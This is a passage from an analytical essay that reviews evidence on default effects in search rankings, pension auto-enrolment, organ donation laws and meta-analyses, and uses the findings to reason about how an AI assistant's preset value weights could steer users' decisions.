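Green tariffs and search engines are option defaults. A default sort order is closer to an assistant's weights, because it affects the criteria by which people compare options. Suppose the two job offers from before are listed with the third job, which scores 6 on pay and 8 on family time. A website that sorts jobs by salary puts all the weight on pay, so it lists job A first, the third job next and job B last. The user who gives pay a weight of 0.35 would rank the third job first, then B, then A. She can still see all three jobs and choose any of them, but the job she would rank last appears first.

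Search results provide a test of how much such an order matters. *An engine not a camera* (2024) describes an online experiment that compared how often people clicked on Google's first six results in the usual order, with the first and second swapped, and with the first and third swapped. These small changes significantly affected which results people clicked on.

Allcott and colleagues made a larger change. They offered Google users $10 to try Bing for two weeks, and for a random half of them, a browser extension reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page. This took a split second, and the users did not know about it. The click-through rate on the top link fell from about 24 to 8 percent, and the rate for all ordinary links fell from about 34 to 27 percent. Users corrected for some of the bad ordering, since they clicked the top link less often, but not all of it, since they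 also clicked less overall.

Users with the reversed results also rated Bing's links as less relevant than other users did, though they did not know the cause. The reversal reduced Bing's market share by an estimated 3.4 points only. This estimate was too uncertain to rule out either no effect or a fall as large as 9 points, so the researchers could not show that the worse results made people leave.

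Search also gives much faster feedback than advice about a job. A person who clicks on a poor result knows within seconds that it did not answer her question. Someone who follows advice that gives family time the wrong weight may not find out for months, and even then may blame the employer. If people only partly correct for badly ordered results when feedback is immediate, they will probably correct less for an assistant's hidden weights.

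None of the experiments described here randomised the starting position of a slider for value weights, so they do not measure how strongly a preset weight influences people's choices. The cookie experiment gives a hint of how many people would adjust one, because its settings menu let them allow some kinds of cookies and refuse others. Only 3 percent did so with the plainest banner, compared with 8 percent when the "reject" button was hidden. Those who chose by category had clear preferences, with 83 percent allowing cookies that remember preferences or make a site work and only 7 percent allowing advertising cookies.

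The 3 percent is probably too low for a comparison tool. The cookie settings were behind an extra click, and people were trying to reach a website, whereas someone who opens a job comparison tool wants to compare jobs. A direct test would start the slider for pay at 0.5 for some users and 0.35 for others. It would have to record both where people leave the slider and which job they take, because a user can ignore the ranking without changing the weights.

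### Defaults that people leave

Some defaults lose most of their effect over time. In 2014 an agreement made Yahoo the default search engine in the American version of the Firefox browser. Vásquez Duque used data from other countries to estimate what Yahoo's American market share would have been without the agreement, and compared this with its actual share. He found a gain of about 2 percent of the desktop search market, or about a fifth of Yahoo's share. Less than a year after the agreement, the effect was no longer statistically different from zero.

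Bing's 40 percent share among the two-day users looks inconsistent with this, but those users agreed to try Bing for money, and the researchers followed them for only two months. Firefox users may also have known more about search engines, since many had presumably installed the browser themselves. Preferences matter too. When people had to choose, 14 percent of those who already used Bing switched to Google, compared with 1.2 percent who switched from Google to Bing.

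People switched away from these search defaults because they already preferred an alternative, encountered the default many times a week and could change it in a few clicks. None of these conditions holds for default weights in a conversation. For example, few people have already decided how much weight to give pay relative to family time.

A default can also fail because a seller wants people to leave it. In the cookie banners, hiding one option changed choices by up to 43 points during normal browsing, which shows how much control the designer of a screen has. A 2019 study that Farronato and colleagues cite found this kind of obstruction in 78.5 percent of cookie banners. Small payments can also overcome a default. When researchers offered Google users $1 to use Bing for two weeks, 31 percent of their searches moved to Bing. The share was 64 percent for $10 and 74 percent for $25, although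 61 percent of users had said that Google was a lot better. A competitor could make the same offers.

If a regulator required assistants to start with equal weights, a company that earned more from recommending the better-paid job could hide the setting or encourage users to change it. The company would have no such reason to undermine weights it had chosen itself. Pressure against those weights would come from outside the company, for instance from an employer that offers a bonus for accepting job B.

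*The Power of Defaults in Consumer Choice* (2026), a review of 61 articles, concludes that opt-out designs get more people to consent, though some conditions weaken or reverse this advantage. It also finds that consent seems to last longer under opt-in or active choice. The search experiment fits this second finding. Among people who met the conditions for the two-week payment, Bing's share fell only from 38 to 35 percent after they made an active choice. In the two-day group, which made no active choice, it fell from 73 to about 40 percent. The electricity experiment does not fit, because at most 7 percent of the original participants dropped out under either design, and those who had opted in tended to leave sooner.

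## What company records show about retirement saving defaults

The default contribution rate in a workplace pension is the closest equivalent to a default weight in the classic research. An employee who puts 3 percent of her pay into a pension gives up some spending now to have more in retirement, so the rate implies a weighting of the future against the present. An employer that presets the rate makes that tradeoff for her until she changes it. Company records cover the same employees for years, so they can show whether people later undo a default's initial effect.

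### Comparing employees who joined before and after a switch

Employers rarely randomise their pension rules, so researchers study what happens when the rules change. Suppose a firm switches from opt-in to automatic enrolment, but only for new employees. Researchers compare people who joined in the year before the switch with people who joined in the year after, once both groups have spent the same time in the job, and attribute any difference in saving to the default. This is reasonable if the firm hired similar people in both years and changed nothing else that affects saving.

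Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published the best-known study of this kind in 2001, using records from a large American corporation. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a review that Madrian co-wrote, reports its main results. Among employees who had been in the job for 3 to 15 months, participation was 37 percent under opt-in and 86 percent under automatic enrolment. Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled employees were still saving at the default rate in the default fund, though some had been there for only three months and may have made changes later.

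In a passage that Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes, Madrian and Shea wrote that only "a tiny fraction" of participants who had not been automatically enrolled chose this combination. The passage also mentions simulations from an earlier version of their paper, in which automatic enrolment led to lower total savings after only a few years than a plan that required people to decide. A default can lower total savings because, although it raises the savings of people who would have saved nothing, it lowers the savings of people who would have picked a higher rate.

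Other large employers had similar results at first. Beshears and colleagues report that automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points after six months in the job, and by 31 to 34 points after three years. A randomised experiment also supports the comparison of employees by joining date. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a salary-linked savings account. Default enrolment raised participation by 40 points, about as much as a 50 percent matching contribution would have.

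### When the preset number changes

The effect of defaults on contribution rates is more relevant to value weights than their effect on participation. One company in the review used a default rate of 3 percent for some new employees and 6 percent for others who joined later. Participation was about the same under both. After 15 to 24 months, 28 percent of employees with the 3 percent default were contributing 3 percent, compared with 4 percent of those with the 6 percent default. The share contributing 6 percent was 24 percent under the lower default and 49 percent under the higher one. Six percent was the lowest rate that earned the full employer match, so many people under the lower default were giving up money.

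When companies raise the default contribution rate, average contributions rise by less than the default does. Choukhmane's *Online Appendix for Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* covers 101 American plans that raised their default rate. Raising the default by 1 percentage point increased average contributions in the first year by about 0.75 points, raising it by 3 points increased them by about 1.5, and raising it by 4 points increased them by about 1.6.

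People also leave extreme defaults more often. Laibson, Madrian and Choi describe a plan with a default contribution rate of 12 percent, where only 25 percent of employees were still at the default after 12 months. In plans with lower defaults, about half stay. Employees who kept the 12 percent rate had lower incomes. Saving that much is harder on a low income, so the people who kept the default may have been those it suited least.

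By analogy, an assistant that gave pay a weight of 0.9 would probably lose more users than one that used 0.5. But employees can see their contribution rate and the deduction on every payslip. An assistant's weights are harder to see, and equal weights will rarely produce a recommendation that looks absurd.

### From a large first effect to a small lasting one

The early studies mostly followed people who stayed with one employer, and often only for a year or two. *Smaller than We Thought* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) included people who changed jobs or took their money out. It covered nine American firms that introduced automatic policies for new employees, and compared 62,430 people who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. Four firms introduced automatic enrolment alone. Two already had it and added automatic escalation, which raises an employee's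 contribution rate by 1 percent of income each year, up to a limit, unless she opts out. Three introduced both together.

To compare people who stayed for different lengths of time, Choi and colleagues converted each person's savings into an equivalent constant contribution rate. This is the steady rate that would have produced the same balance by the time she left, with investments growing by 5 percent a year and no employer contributions. If she was in the job for T months and left with a balance of b, expressed as a share of her annual salary, the rate is

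12 × b × (1.05^(1/12) − 1) / (1.05^(T/12) − 1)

The equivalent rate is proportional to the balance, so someone who contributes 4 percent without an employer match and withdraws half the money on leaving has an equivalent rate of 2 percent. The average across employees estimates the steady state, which is what people would save if every later employer had the same plan and they behaved the same way in every job.

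Choi and colleagues then estimated the effect several times, adding one realistic feature each time. The table shows the increase in the equivalent rate as a percentage of income, adjusted for pay, age, sex and time in the job.

| What the estimate includes | Automatic enrolment | Escalation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year projected forward, assuming 85% accept escalation | – | 1.82 | 3.50 |
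| First year projected forward, with actual acceptance | 2.20 | 0.82 | 3.12 |
| Contributions over five years | 1.84 | 0.66 | 2.41 |
| Employer money lost on leaving early | 1.48 | 0.60 | 1.84 |
| Withdrawals | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

For automatic enrolment, the first reduction, from 2.20 to 1.84, comes from what people chose to contribute after their first year. Employees under opt-in gradually joined or raised their rates, and at two of the four firms they did so faster than the automatically enrolled employees. At a third firm, most of the catching up happened within the first year, with the gap between the two groups falling from 2.3 percent of income at the opt-out deadline to 0.6 percent by month 12. So the gap narrowed largely because people corrected the opt-in default of saving nothing.

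The second reduction, to 1.48, reflects the rules on matching contributions. At most of the firms, employees fully owned the employer's contributions only after several years. Between 43 and 90 percent of new employees, depending on the firm, left within five years, and many forfeited some of that money.

Withdrawals account for the largest reduction, to 0.62. People who left a job withdrew 42 percent of their balances on average. Automatically enrolled employees withdrew a larger share because they more often left with small balances. Employers could pay out balances below $1,000 without the employee's consent, and nearly all of that money left the retirement system. At one firm with a default contribution rate of only 2 percent, automatic enrolment raised the share of employees contributing by 72 percentage points in the fourth month, but its lasting effect on savings was 0.17 percent of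 income.

Only part of this decline comes from people correcting a default. Later contribution choices account for 0.36 points of the 1.58-point fall, or about 23 percent. The forfeited employer money has little to do with what employees want. Withdrawals are harder to interpret, since some were compulsory and others may have been a late way of rejecting the default. Beshears and colleagues add that a withdrawal may be good for someone who needs money between jobs.

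Escalation had an even smaller effect, because fewer people accepted it than earlier work had suggested. In 21 plans that escalated contributions by default, 43 percent of employees accepted the first increase, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third. At the five escalation firms in the main analysis, 40 percent accepted the first increase. These rates count people who already contributed at or above the limit as not accepting. Among people below the limit in the 21 plans, 54 percent accepted the first increase. The older estimate of 85 percent came from a study that mostly recorded whether people had opted out before the first increase was due, so it could miss people who opted out when it arrived.

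Choi and colleagues conclude that most employees who accepted automatic escalation would have raised their contributions at a similar pace anyway, because contributions rose about as quickly among employees without the policy. They also estimated the effect at a higher acceptance rate of about 60 percent, which the investment company Vanguard reports for its plans. The effect rose only to 0.87 percent of income, even assuming that none of the extra increases would have happened otherwise.

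These estimates are quite uncertain. NBER's *Nudges and Retirement Saving* (2024), which summarises a version from August 2024, gives 0.3 percent for escalation, while the December version gives 0.2. Without the adjustment for pay and other differences, the December estimate would be 0.7 percent. At one of the two firms behind that number, employees who joined after the change earned about $5,800 a year more than those who joined before it, so the two groups were less alike than the method requires. The averages also count every firm equally, although more than half of the employees worked at one of them. The result for automatic enrolment is more robust, at 0.6 percent with the adjustment and 0.7 without it, but it comes from only four firms, whose individual effects ranged from 0.08 to 1.37 percent of income.

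Borrowing can offset some of the remaining gain. When Britain introduced automatic enrolment, the government assigned small employers a starting date at random. Beshears and colleagues used this to estimate that each month of enrolment added £32 to £38 to pension contributions and £7 to unsecured debt. In a review, Reuter also concludes that the long-run effects on saving are smaller than the short-run ones, and that people borrow to fund some of the saving.

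Automatic enrolment can change some people's savings a lot even when it changes the average only a little. In the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, it cut the share of employees with no savings from their time in the job by 12 percentage points, even after withdrawals. In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2025) used records from more than 100 American plans and a British panel of workers. He found that automatic enrolment raised average savings only modestly after three years but made savings significantly less unequal.

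### Inferring preferences from the people who stay

An employee who stays at 3 percent may want to save 3 percent, or she may want to save 8 percent and never get round to it. Economists try to separate these cases by modelling the cost of leaving a default, including the time it takes and the mental effort of deciding. In the simple version in Choukhmane's appendix, a worker with wage w chooses the share s of her pay to save so as to maximise

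u((1 − s)w − k) + δV(s)

Here u is the value she gets from spending today, V(s) is the value of her position next period, which rises with her savings, and δ is how much the future counts for her. The cost k applies only if she picks a rate other than the default.

In this model, δ is the employee's own value weight on the future. She leaves the default only if another rate would be better for her by at least k. If she stays, an observer learns that δ lies within a certain range. A larger k widens that range, so the observer learns less about what people want from how many of them keep the default.

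In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll and colleagues study when an employer should require an active choice instead of enrolling people by default. They model workers with present bias, who give extra weight to the present and so put off the effort of enrolling. Their evidence comes from the company described earlier that stopped requiring new employees to return a form. Three months into the job, participation was 28 percentage points higher under active choice than under opt-in, which took two and a half years to reach the same level. Beshears and colleagues take this as a sign that most employees believe they should save but procrastinate. On this view, failing to enrol is weak evidence of what people prefer, and what they choose when they must answer is a much better guide.

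Active choice is most attractive when employees differ widely, because a single default then suits few of them. For the same reason, it is a candidate for a neutral design. One weakness of the model is that it assumes people change their contribution rate at most once at a given company. At the automatic enrolment firms, Choi and colleagues found that about half of the employees who stayed for five years had changed their rate at least twice after their fourth month.

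*The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) needed much larger costs of switching to explain why workers stay at the default. A 2019 version of Choukhmane's paper puts their estimate at about $2,000 on average, and above $3,000 for the 60 percent of workers who face any cost at all. If the cost is that high, we can infer very little about workers' preferences from their staying at a default. Few people would pay $2,000 to avoid a form, so the estimate may partly measure procrastination or inattention. Whether those should count as costs to the worker affects which default is best for her. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov therefore calculated bounds on the gains and losses from different defaults under several models of behaviour.

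Choukhmane estimates a much smaller cost, about $250 each time a worker changes her contribution rate, because workers in his model can make up for low saving later. Suppose a worker earns $40,000 and her employer adds 50 cents for every dollar she contributes, up to 6 percent of her pay. She wants to put $2,400 into her pension over two years. If she contributes 3 percent each year, she puts in $1,200 and receives $600 from her employer each time. She ends up with the same total if she contributes nothing in the first year and 6 percent in the second, because she then puts in $2,400 and receives $1,200. Someone who modeled only the first year would count a $600 loss and conclude that enrolling must have seemed very costly to her.

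Catching up works only if she stays in the job and wants to contribute less than the matched maximum on average. Someone who wants to contribute 6 percent every year can't recover a missed match. Still, because workers can sometimes catch up, a modest cost can explain a lot of passivity.

Choukhmane's 2019 working paper models workers as fairly ordinary planners who keep a default when changing it isn't worth $250 to them. In the model, if policymakers value the future exactly as workers do, opt-in is better than automatic enrolment, because tax breaks and matching contributions already push people to save too much for retirement. Automatic enrolment becomes better if policymakers are more patient than workers or care more about people on low incomes. Which default is better therefore depends on how much weight the policymaker gives the future, and the default rate sets that same weight for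 employees.

Choukhmane tested whether a fixed cost of changing the contribution rate explains default effects better than endowment does. Under loss aversion or anchoring on the preset number, a higher default rate should not lower participation. But in plans that raised an existing default, participation fell by 0.5 to 2.9 percentage points. A fixed cost explains this drop. A worker who would have accepted a 3 percent default may find 6 percent worth changing, and once she is changing it, she may as well choose the rate she likes best, even if it is zero.

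The evidence that workers deliberately make up for earlier choices is less firm. In Britain, workers who moved from an employer with automatic enrolment to one with opt-in were 12.8 percentage points less likely to join the new pension than workers who made the same kind of move without having been automatically enrolled before. Choukhmane interprets this as a sign that they had already saved more and so needed to save less. But some may have simply expected the new employer to enrol them soon, as the law was about to require. Among workers whose new employer was not due to start automatic enrolment within a year, the gap was 7.5 points and not statistically significant. When the new employer also enrolled people automatically, the earlier enrolment made almost no difference.

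### Correction and accumulation under repeated advice

People who ask an assistant for advice every week are in some ways like employees who receive a payslip every month. Suppose a user regularly asks whether to take an extra evening shift. She would give pay a weight of 0.35, but the assistant uses 0.5, so she works one more shift a month than her own weights would justify. After a year she will have worked 12 extra shifts, unless she notices that she is rarely at home and starts to decline them.

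The pension records suggest that she could correct part of this tilt, but slowly, even when the facts are easy to see. In Choukhmane's 2019 data, the median worker under opt-in took about three years to catch up with the median automatically enrolled worker in total contributions. In the four firms Choi and colleagues studied, most of the gap projected from the first year remained when they used five years of contributions, before they counted forfeited money and withdrawals. Workers could catch up because saving more later can make up for saving less now. Extra evenings at home next year can make up for some of those missed this year, but not for a school play. She may get no second chance at a job or a medical treatment, so the first piece of advice matters most there.

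Whether people correct a default also depends on whether they notice it. Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter, in *Opt-in or Opt-out*, studied Germany's introduction of automatic enrolment in the public pension for low-income employees. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 23 percentage points even though most people opted out, and the effect was stronger among those who did not know whether they were enrolled. Users are even less likely to know which weights an assistant applies, so a tilt in those weights could last longer.

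Changing jobs can reset an employee's pension contributions to a default rate, and starting a new conversation can likewise reset an assistant's weights. Under automatic escalation, an employee who has worked her way up to 6 percent may start again at 3 percent with her next employer. A user who tells the assistant on Monday that family time matters more to her may get equal weights again on Thursday if it keeps no record of what she said and she forgets to repeat it. Choi and colleagues suggest that contribution rates could follow workers automatically from one job to the next. The equivalent for an assistant would be to remember the user's weights between conversations.

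## What organ donation laws show about defaults

When a default enrols an employee in a pension plan, her employer deducts the money every month and nobody else has to agree. A default can also make someone an organ donor on paper, but her organs reach a patient only if she dies in particular circumstances, the hospital acts in time and, in most countries, her family consents. Pension defaults had a smaller effect on lasting savings than on enrolment, and the gap between the recorded choice and its outcome is wider for organ donation.

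### Consent on paper

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein prompted much of this research with a short article in 2003. They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group read that residents were not organ donors unless they opted in, another read that residents were donors unless they opted out, and a third had to choose without a default. In the opt-in group, 42 percent agreed to be donors, compared with 82 percent in the opt-out group and 79 percent in the group without a default. Changing status took one mouse click, so effort can't explain much of the 40-point gap between the first two groups. The opt-out group hardly differed from the group without a default, which suggests that most participants favoured donation and that the opt-in default kept many of them from choosing it.

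Johnson and Goldstein then compared 11 European countries. In the four with opt-in laws, an average of 15 percent of people consented to donation, ranging from 4 percent in Denmark to 28 percent in the Netherlands. In the seven with opt-out laws, the average was 98 percent, and the lowest rate was 86 percent, in Sweden.

These figures are easy to misread because "consent" means something different under each law. In the opt-in countries, Johnson and Goldstein counted people who had registered as donors, but in the opt-out countries they counted everyone who had not registered an objection, including people who had never heard of the register. An opt-out country where nobody had thought about organ donation would therefore have a consent rate of 100 percent.

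*Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Netherlands switched to opt-out in July 2020 and set out to record a decision for every adult. By January 2026, 34 percent had registered as donors, 31 percent had refused and 11 percent had left the decision to relatives or another person. The other 24 percent had not responded and were registered as having "no objection". Counting them as consenting gives a consent rate of 58 percent, although only 34 percent said yes.

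Johnson and Goldstein found a much smaller difference between opt-out and opt-in countries in actual donations than in consent rates, which differed by more than 80 percentage points. They compared donations in 17 European countries between 1991 and 2001, adjusting for factors such as transplant infrastructure, education and religion. They estimated 16.4 deceased donors per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in, a difference of about 16 percent.

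### Families and hospitals

Few deaths leave organs that surgeons can use. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2019) cites an estimate of at most 14,000 potential donors a year in the United States. After such a death, hospital staff usually ask the family, even if the person had registered. *Opt-out defaults do not increase donation rates*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports the psychologist Ralph Hertwig's testimony to a German parliamentary committee. He cited a comparison of 54 countries. In 15 of the 19 opt-out countries that let people record a wish to donate, doctors overrule that wish if the family objects.

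Families also treat a default as weak evidence of what the person wanted. In England and the Netherlands, Jansen and colleagues found that fewer than half of families agreed to donation when the law presumed consent. Dutch families generally supported donation when the person had registered consent. An opt-out law therefore adds the people whose families are most likely to refuse.

The choice of measure can make the same law look successful or useless. In the Netherlands, the share of families who agreed when asked rose from 42 percent in 2019 to 60 percent in 2021. But many people had by then registered a refusal, and staff no longer asked their families, so these cases dropped out of the calculation. Among potential donors with a known registration, the share who had refused rose from 20 percent in 2019 to 39 percent in 2025. Across all potential donors, consent rose only from 33.8 to 35.8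 percent, which was not a statistically significant change. (The paper's summary table labels the two Dutch periods the other way round, but its yearly totals fit this order.)

In England, the equivalent figure fell slightly, from 37.0 to 35.6 percent. The share of English families who agreed when asked fell from 69 percent in 2020 to 57 percent in 2025. A government-commissioned evaluation concluded that the law was unlikely to have caused this. Jansen and colleagues point to a sharp fall in public opinion of the National Health Service over the same years.

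Hospitals matter at least as much as families. Spain adopted an opt-out system in 1979, but its donation rate began to rise only ten years later. Researchers attribute the delay to the later introduction of transplant coordinators and training. England now has a similar legal framework, yet *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems* notes that its donation rate remains far below Spain's 46.7 donors per million in 2022. In Germany, the share of people carrying a donor card rose from 22 to 40 percent between 2012 and 2022, while the donation rate fell.

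### Whether changing the law raises donation

Steffel and colleagues make the strongest case for opt-out laws. They reviewed experiments, comparisons between countries and studies of countries that changed their laws, and concluded that opt-out often increases consent, donations and transplants. Across 14 comparisons between countries, donation was on average about 30 percent higher under opt-out. They describe opt-out as one factor among many and recommend combining it with simple registration, support for families and better hospital infrastructure.

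Factors other than the default may explain the results of the comparisons between countries. Five of the 14 comparisons did not adjust for differences between the countries, and three of the 14 found no clear difference. Felder and Abbasi (2025), in *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?*, explain why adjustment is difficult. In their sample of 26 countries, 10 of the 16 opt-out countries had a Catholic majority, compared with 2 of the 10 opt-in countries. All five common-law countries had opt-in rules. Only the Netherlands changed its law between 2002 and 2022, so it is hard to separate the law's effect from that of religion or legal tradition.

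Most studies of a single country before and after a switch to opt-out also found more donation. After Belgium switched in 1986, kidney donation roughly doubled, and in Singapore it rose more than sixfold. These studies did not adjust for other changes, so some of the growth may have come from better transplant medicine rather than the law. In Chile, donation fell by 29 percent in the two years after the switch.

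Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, tried to separate the law's effect from such trends. They identified 39 opt-out countries, but only Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales had enough data and a legal change that altered practice. They modeled each country with its own starting level and yearly growth, estimated how donation shifted when the law changed, and adjusted separately for the pandemic. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7 percent a year regardless of the law. After a switch to opt-out, the odds were an estimated 1.67 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval from 6.58 percent lower to 3.51 percent higher. Donation did not grow faster after a switch either.

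*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compares six countries that switched to opt-out (Slovakia, Argentina, Wales, England, the Netherlands and Scotland) with 18 that kept opt-in between 2000 and 2023. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which estimates the law's effect by subtracting the change in donation rates in countries that kept opt-in from the change in countries that switched. The estimated effect was a rise of 1.21 deceased donors per million, or 7 percent, but the interval ran from a fall of 0.70 to a rise of 3.12.

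The table shows the estimates on a common scale. Because donation is rare, a change in the odds is almost the same as a change in the rate.

| Comparison | Deceased donation under opt-out | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Goldstein: 17 European countries | 16% higher | – |
| Steffel and colleagues: average of 14 comparisons | about 30% higher | – |
| Dallacker and colleagues: five countries before and after switching | 1.7% lower | 6.6% lower to 3.5% higher |
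| Güntürkün and colleagues: six switching countries against 18 others | 7% higher | 4% lower to 19% higher |

Neither newer study found a significant rise. The estimate by Güntürkün and colleagues is compatible with a gain of 16 percent but not 30 percent. Dallacker and colleagues' estimate rules out even a gain of 5 percent, but its interval is probably too narrow because the model assumes that the law had the same effect in all five countries. Güntürkün and colleagues' estimates for individual countries range from 5.2 more donors per million in Argentina to 3.3 fewer in England.

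Argentina and Wales are in both samples, and Güntürkün and colleagues found large gains in the two countries. They measured these gains against countries that kept opt-in, while Dallacker and colleagues measured each country against its own trend. If donation in Argentina was already growing faster than elsewhere, only the first method would count some of that growth as an effect of the law. The pandemic adds to the uncertainty, since three of the six countries in the larger sample switched to opt-out in 2020 or 2021.

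Dallacker and colleagues also cite an analysis predicting that organ recovery would rise by 0 to 5 percent if a country changed only the default and hospitals continued to respect families' wishes. An increase of that size fits the newer studies better than the 30 percent average, which probably includes differences between countries that the laws did not cause.

### Fewer living donors

A default can also affect behaviour that it does not cover. Opt-out laws do not apply to people who donate a kidney or part of their liver while alive. Yet Güntürkün and colleagues estimated that living donors fell by 4.59 per million, or 29 percent, after a switch to opt-out, with an interval of 0.55 to 8.63 per million. The estimated fall in deceased and living donors combined was 3.38 per million, which was not statistically significant.

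They suggest that people under an opt-out law assume there are already enough organs. To test this, they surveyed 435 people in Germany and Austria and ran three randomised experiments with another 4,528 people. In the first experiment, participants imagined living in a country with an opt-in or opt-out law, where 15 or 85 percent of people were registered as donors. Willingness to donate to friends, acquaintances and distant relatives averaged 3.9 on a 7-point scale under opt-in with 15 percent registered, and was 0.27 points lower under opt-out with 85 percent registered. Willingness to donate to close family did not differ.

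This explanation accounts for only part of the estimated fall. In the next experiment, with 1,582 Germans, the opt-out law lowered willingness to donate to people outside the close family by about 0.1 points at most. Güntürkün and colleagues report that altruistic donations made up 10 percent of living kidney donations in Britain in 2019–20 and 7 percent in the United States in 2021. If donations to close relatives are unaffected, losing altruistic donors could hardly reduce the total by 29 percent, unless those percentages leave out many donations to friends.

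The fall in living donors is disputed. The University of Basel's *Does the opt-out system lead to crowding-out of living organ donations?* summarises a critique by Stefan Felder, who argues that the result depends heavily on Turkey and Cyprus, two comparison countries with very volatile rates of living donation. Güntürkün and colleagues had also allowed for people reacting to a law up to three years before it took effect. When Felder removed this assumption, the fall in living donors disappeared and the rise in deceased donors became significant. He attributes the declines after 2020 to the pandemic, but Güntürkün and colleagues report that their results pointed in the same direction when they excluded 2020 to 2023.

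Felder does not reject the idea of crowding out altogether. In their model, Felder and Abbasi consider someone whose relative needs a kidney. Suppose the transplant is worth u to the relative, the donor gives the relative's benefit a weight of α, and donating costs the donor l. If the chance of getting a deceased donor's kidney is p, she donates when

α(1 − p)u ≥ l

When deceased donors supply more organs, fewer relatives volunteer to donate. Living donation rates are higher in opt-in countries than in opt-out countries, and Felder and Abbasi attribute half of the difference to the smaller supply of deceased donors' kidneys in opt-in countries. This mechanism requires supply to actually increase, whereas the one that Güntürkün and colleagues propose requires only that people believe it has.

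### Accepting a recommendation and acting on it

One experiment that Steffel and colleagues review shows that a recorded choice can lead to little action. Moseley and Stoker offered British adults who were not yet donors a link to the official donor register. Some had to tick a box to visit the site, and others had to untick one to avoid it. Agreement and visits to the site were 53 percent higher when the box was already ticked, but fewer than 1 percent of all 4,005 participants completed their registration.

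A user who accepts an assistant's recommendation of job A is in a similar position. She still has to sign the contract, resign from her current job and perhaps persuade her partner. Suppose the assistant's weights raise the number of users who intend to take job A from 40 to 60 in every 100. If 36 of the original 40 sign, but only 12 of the 20 whom the assistant swayed, the weights add 12 signings per 100 users rather than 20. An experiment that recorded only which job people picked on the screen would miss this difference. The loss could be smaller, because users who agreed after reading the assistant's reasons may be more committed than people who never answered a letter about organ donation.

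Advice against doing something takes less follow-through than advice to do it. In the Netherlands, a refusal to donate organs is final, while presumed consent still needs the family's agreement. A user whose assistant advises her to stay in her current job can follow that advice by letting the offer of job B lapse. Default weights may therefore have more lasting effects on the options people give up than on those they have to pursue. An agent that sends out applications itself removes some of the steps needed to pursue an option.

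An assistant's weights could also affect what users do outside the decision. A user who believes the assistant has already taken family time into account may not ask the new employer about evening work. Similarly, people who believe an opt-out law has solved the organ shortage may do less to address it, although the evidence that this belief changes behavior is still weak.

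## How large default effects are on average

Opt-out contracts raised the share of German households on green electricity roughly tenfold, while opt-out donation laws barely changed the number of organs that reached patients. In a meta-analysis, researchers convert results as different as these to a common scale and average them. The published average for defaults is large, but researchers disagree about how much of it comes from publication bias and whether an average of such different studies is useful in a new setting.

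### The average across 58 datasets

Jachimowicz and colleagues searched five databases, conference abstracts and two academic mailing lists until May 2017. They kept every study that compared an opt-out with an opt-in condition and reported enough detail to calculate Cohen's d. This left 58 datasets from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants.

People chose an option more often when it was the default, with an average d of 0.68 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Results from the same article tend to resemble each other, and an analysis that allowed for this gave an average of 0.63 (0.47 to 0.80). In the 38 datasets that recorded a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it by an average of 27 percentage points. For comparison, Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an effect of 0.23 for healthy-eating nudges.

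If the shares under the two defaults are equally far above and below 50 percent, the arcsine formula gives a gap of sin(d/2). A d of 0.68 then means about 67 percent against 33, a gap of about 33 percentage points. If only 2 percent of people choose the option under opt-in, the same d corresponds to a share of about 21 percent under opt-out, a gap of 19 points.

Households in the German electricity experiment made up 57 percent of the 73,675 people, so the total is less impressive than it sounds. That experiment did not dominate the average because Jachimowicz and colleagues used a random-effects model, which lets the true effect differ between studies. When true effects differ a lot, a huge experiment provides little more information about their average than a small one does, so the model gives the two similar weights.

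Defaults significantly increased the share choosing the default option in 46 of the 58 datasets, had no significant effect in ten, and significantly reduced that share in two.

### Two defaults and no baseline

Jachimowicz and colleagues excluded studies that compared a default only with active choice. When a study had opt-in, opt-out and active-choice groups, they used only the first two. The 27 points are therefore the difference between two opposite defaults, and the difference between a default and no default could be much smaller.

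If nobody reacts against a default, about 27 people in 100 follow it on average and the other 73 choose the same thing either way. But the gap between opt-out and opt-in doesn't show how much each default changed people's choices. Suppose 60 percent take an option under opt-out and 33 percent under opt-in. If 58 percent would take it when there is no default, opt-in lowers the share by 25 points and opt-out raises it by only 2. If 35 percent would take it, opt-out raises the share by 25 points and opt-in lowers it by only 2.

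The experiments described earlier include both kinds of result. In Johnson and Goldstein's organ donation experiment, people agreed to donate almost as often without a default as under opt-out. On the mock government website, however, people chose the identity card far more often when it was preselected than when there was no default.

The same gap in the evidence affects any forecast about an AI assistant. The 27 points correspond to the difference between users of two assistants whose weights favour different jobs. Estimating the difference between users of one assistant and people who decide without a recommendation requires a baseline. If that baseline lay exactly halfway between the two groups of users, a default would change the choices of 13 or 14 people in 100. Jachimowicz and colleagues recommend that future studies include an active-choice group, which would provide a baseline and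 show what people want when nothing is preselected.

### Why the results differ

The usual measure of heterogeneity, I², estimates the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than chance. For defaults it was 98 percent. Large samples raise I² because they reduce chance variation, but it was still 93 percent when Jachimowicz and colleagues left out datasets with more than 1,000 people.

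About 30 percent of the variation was between articles and 64 percent was between studies within the same article. Studies in the same article presumably share a subject and method more often than studies in different articles, so small features of the design may matter as much as the broad topic.

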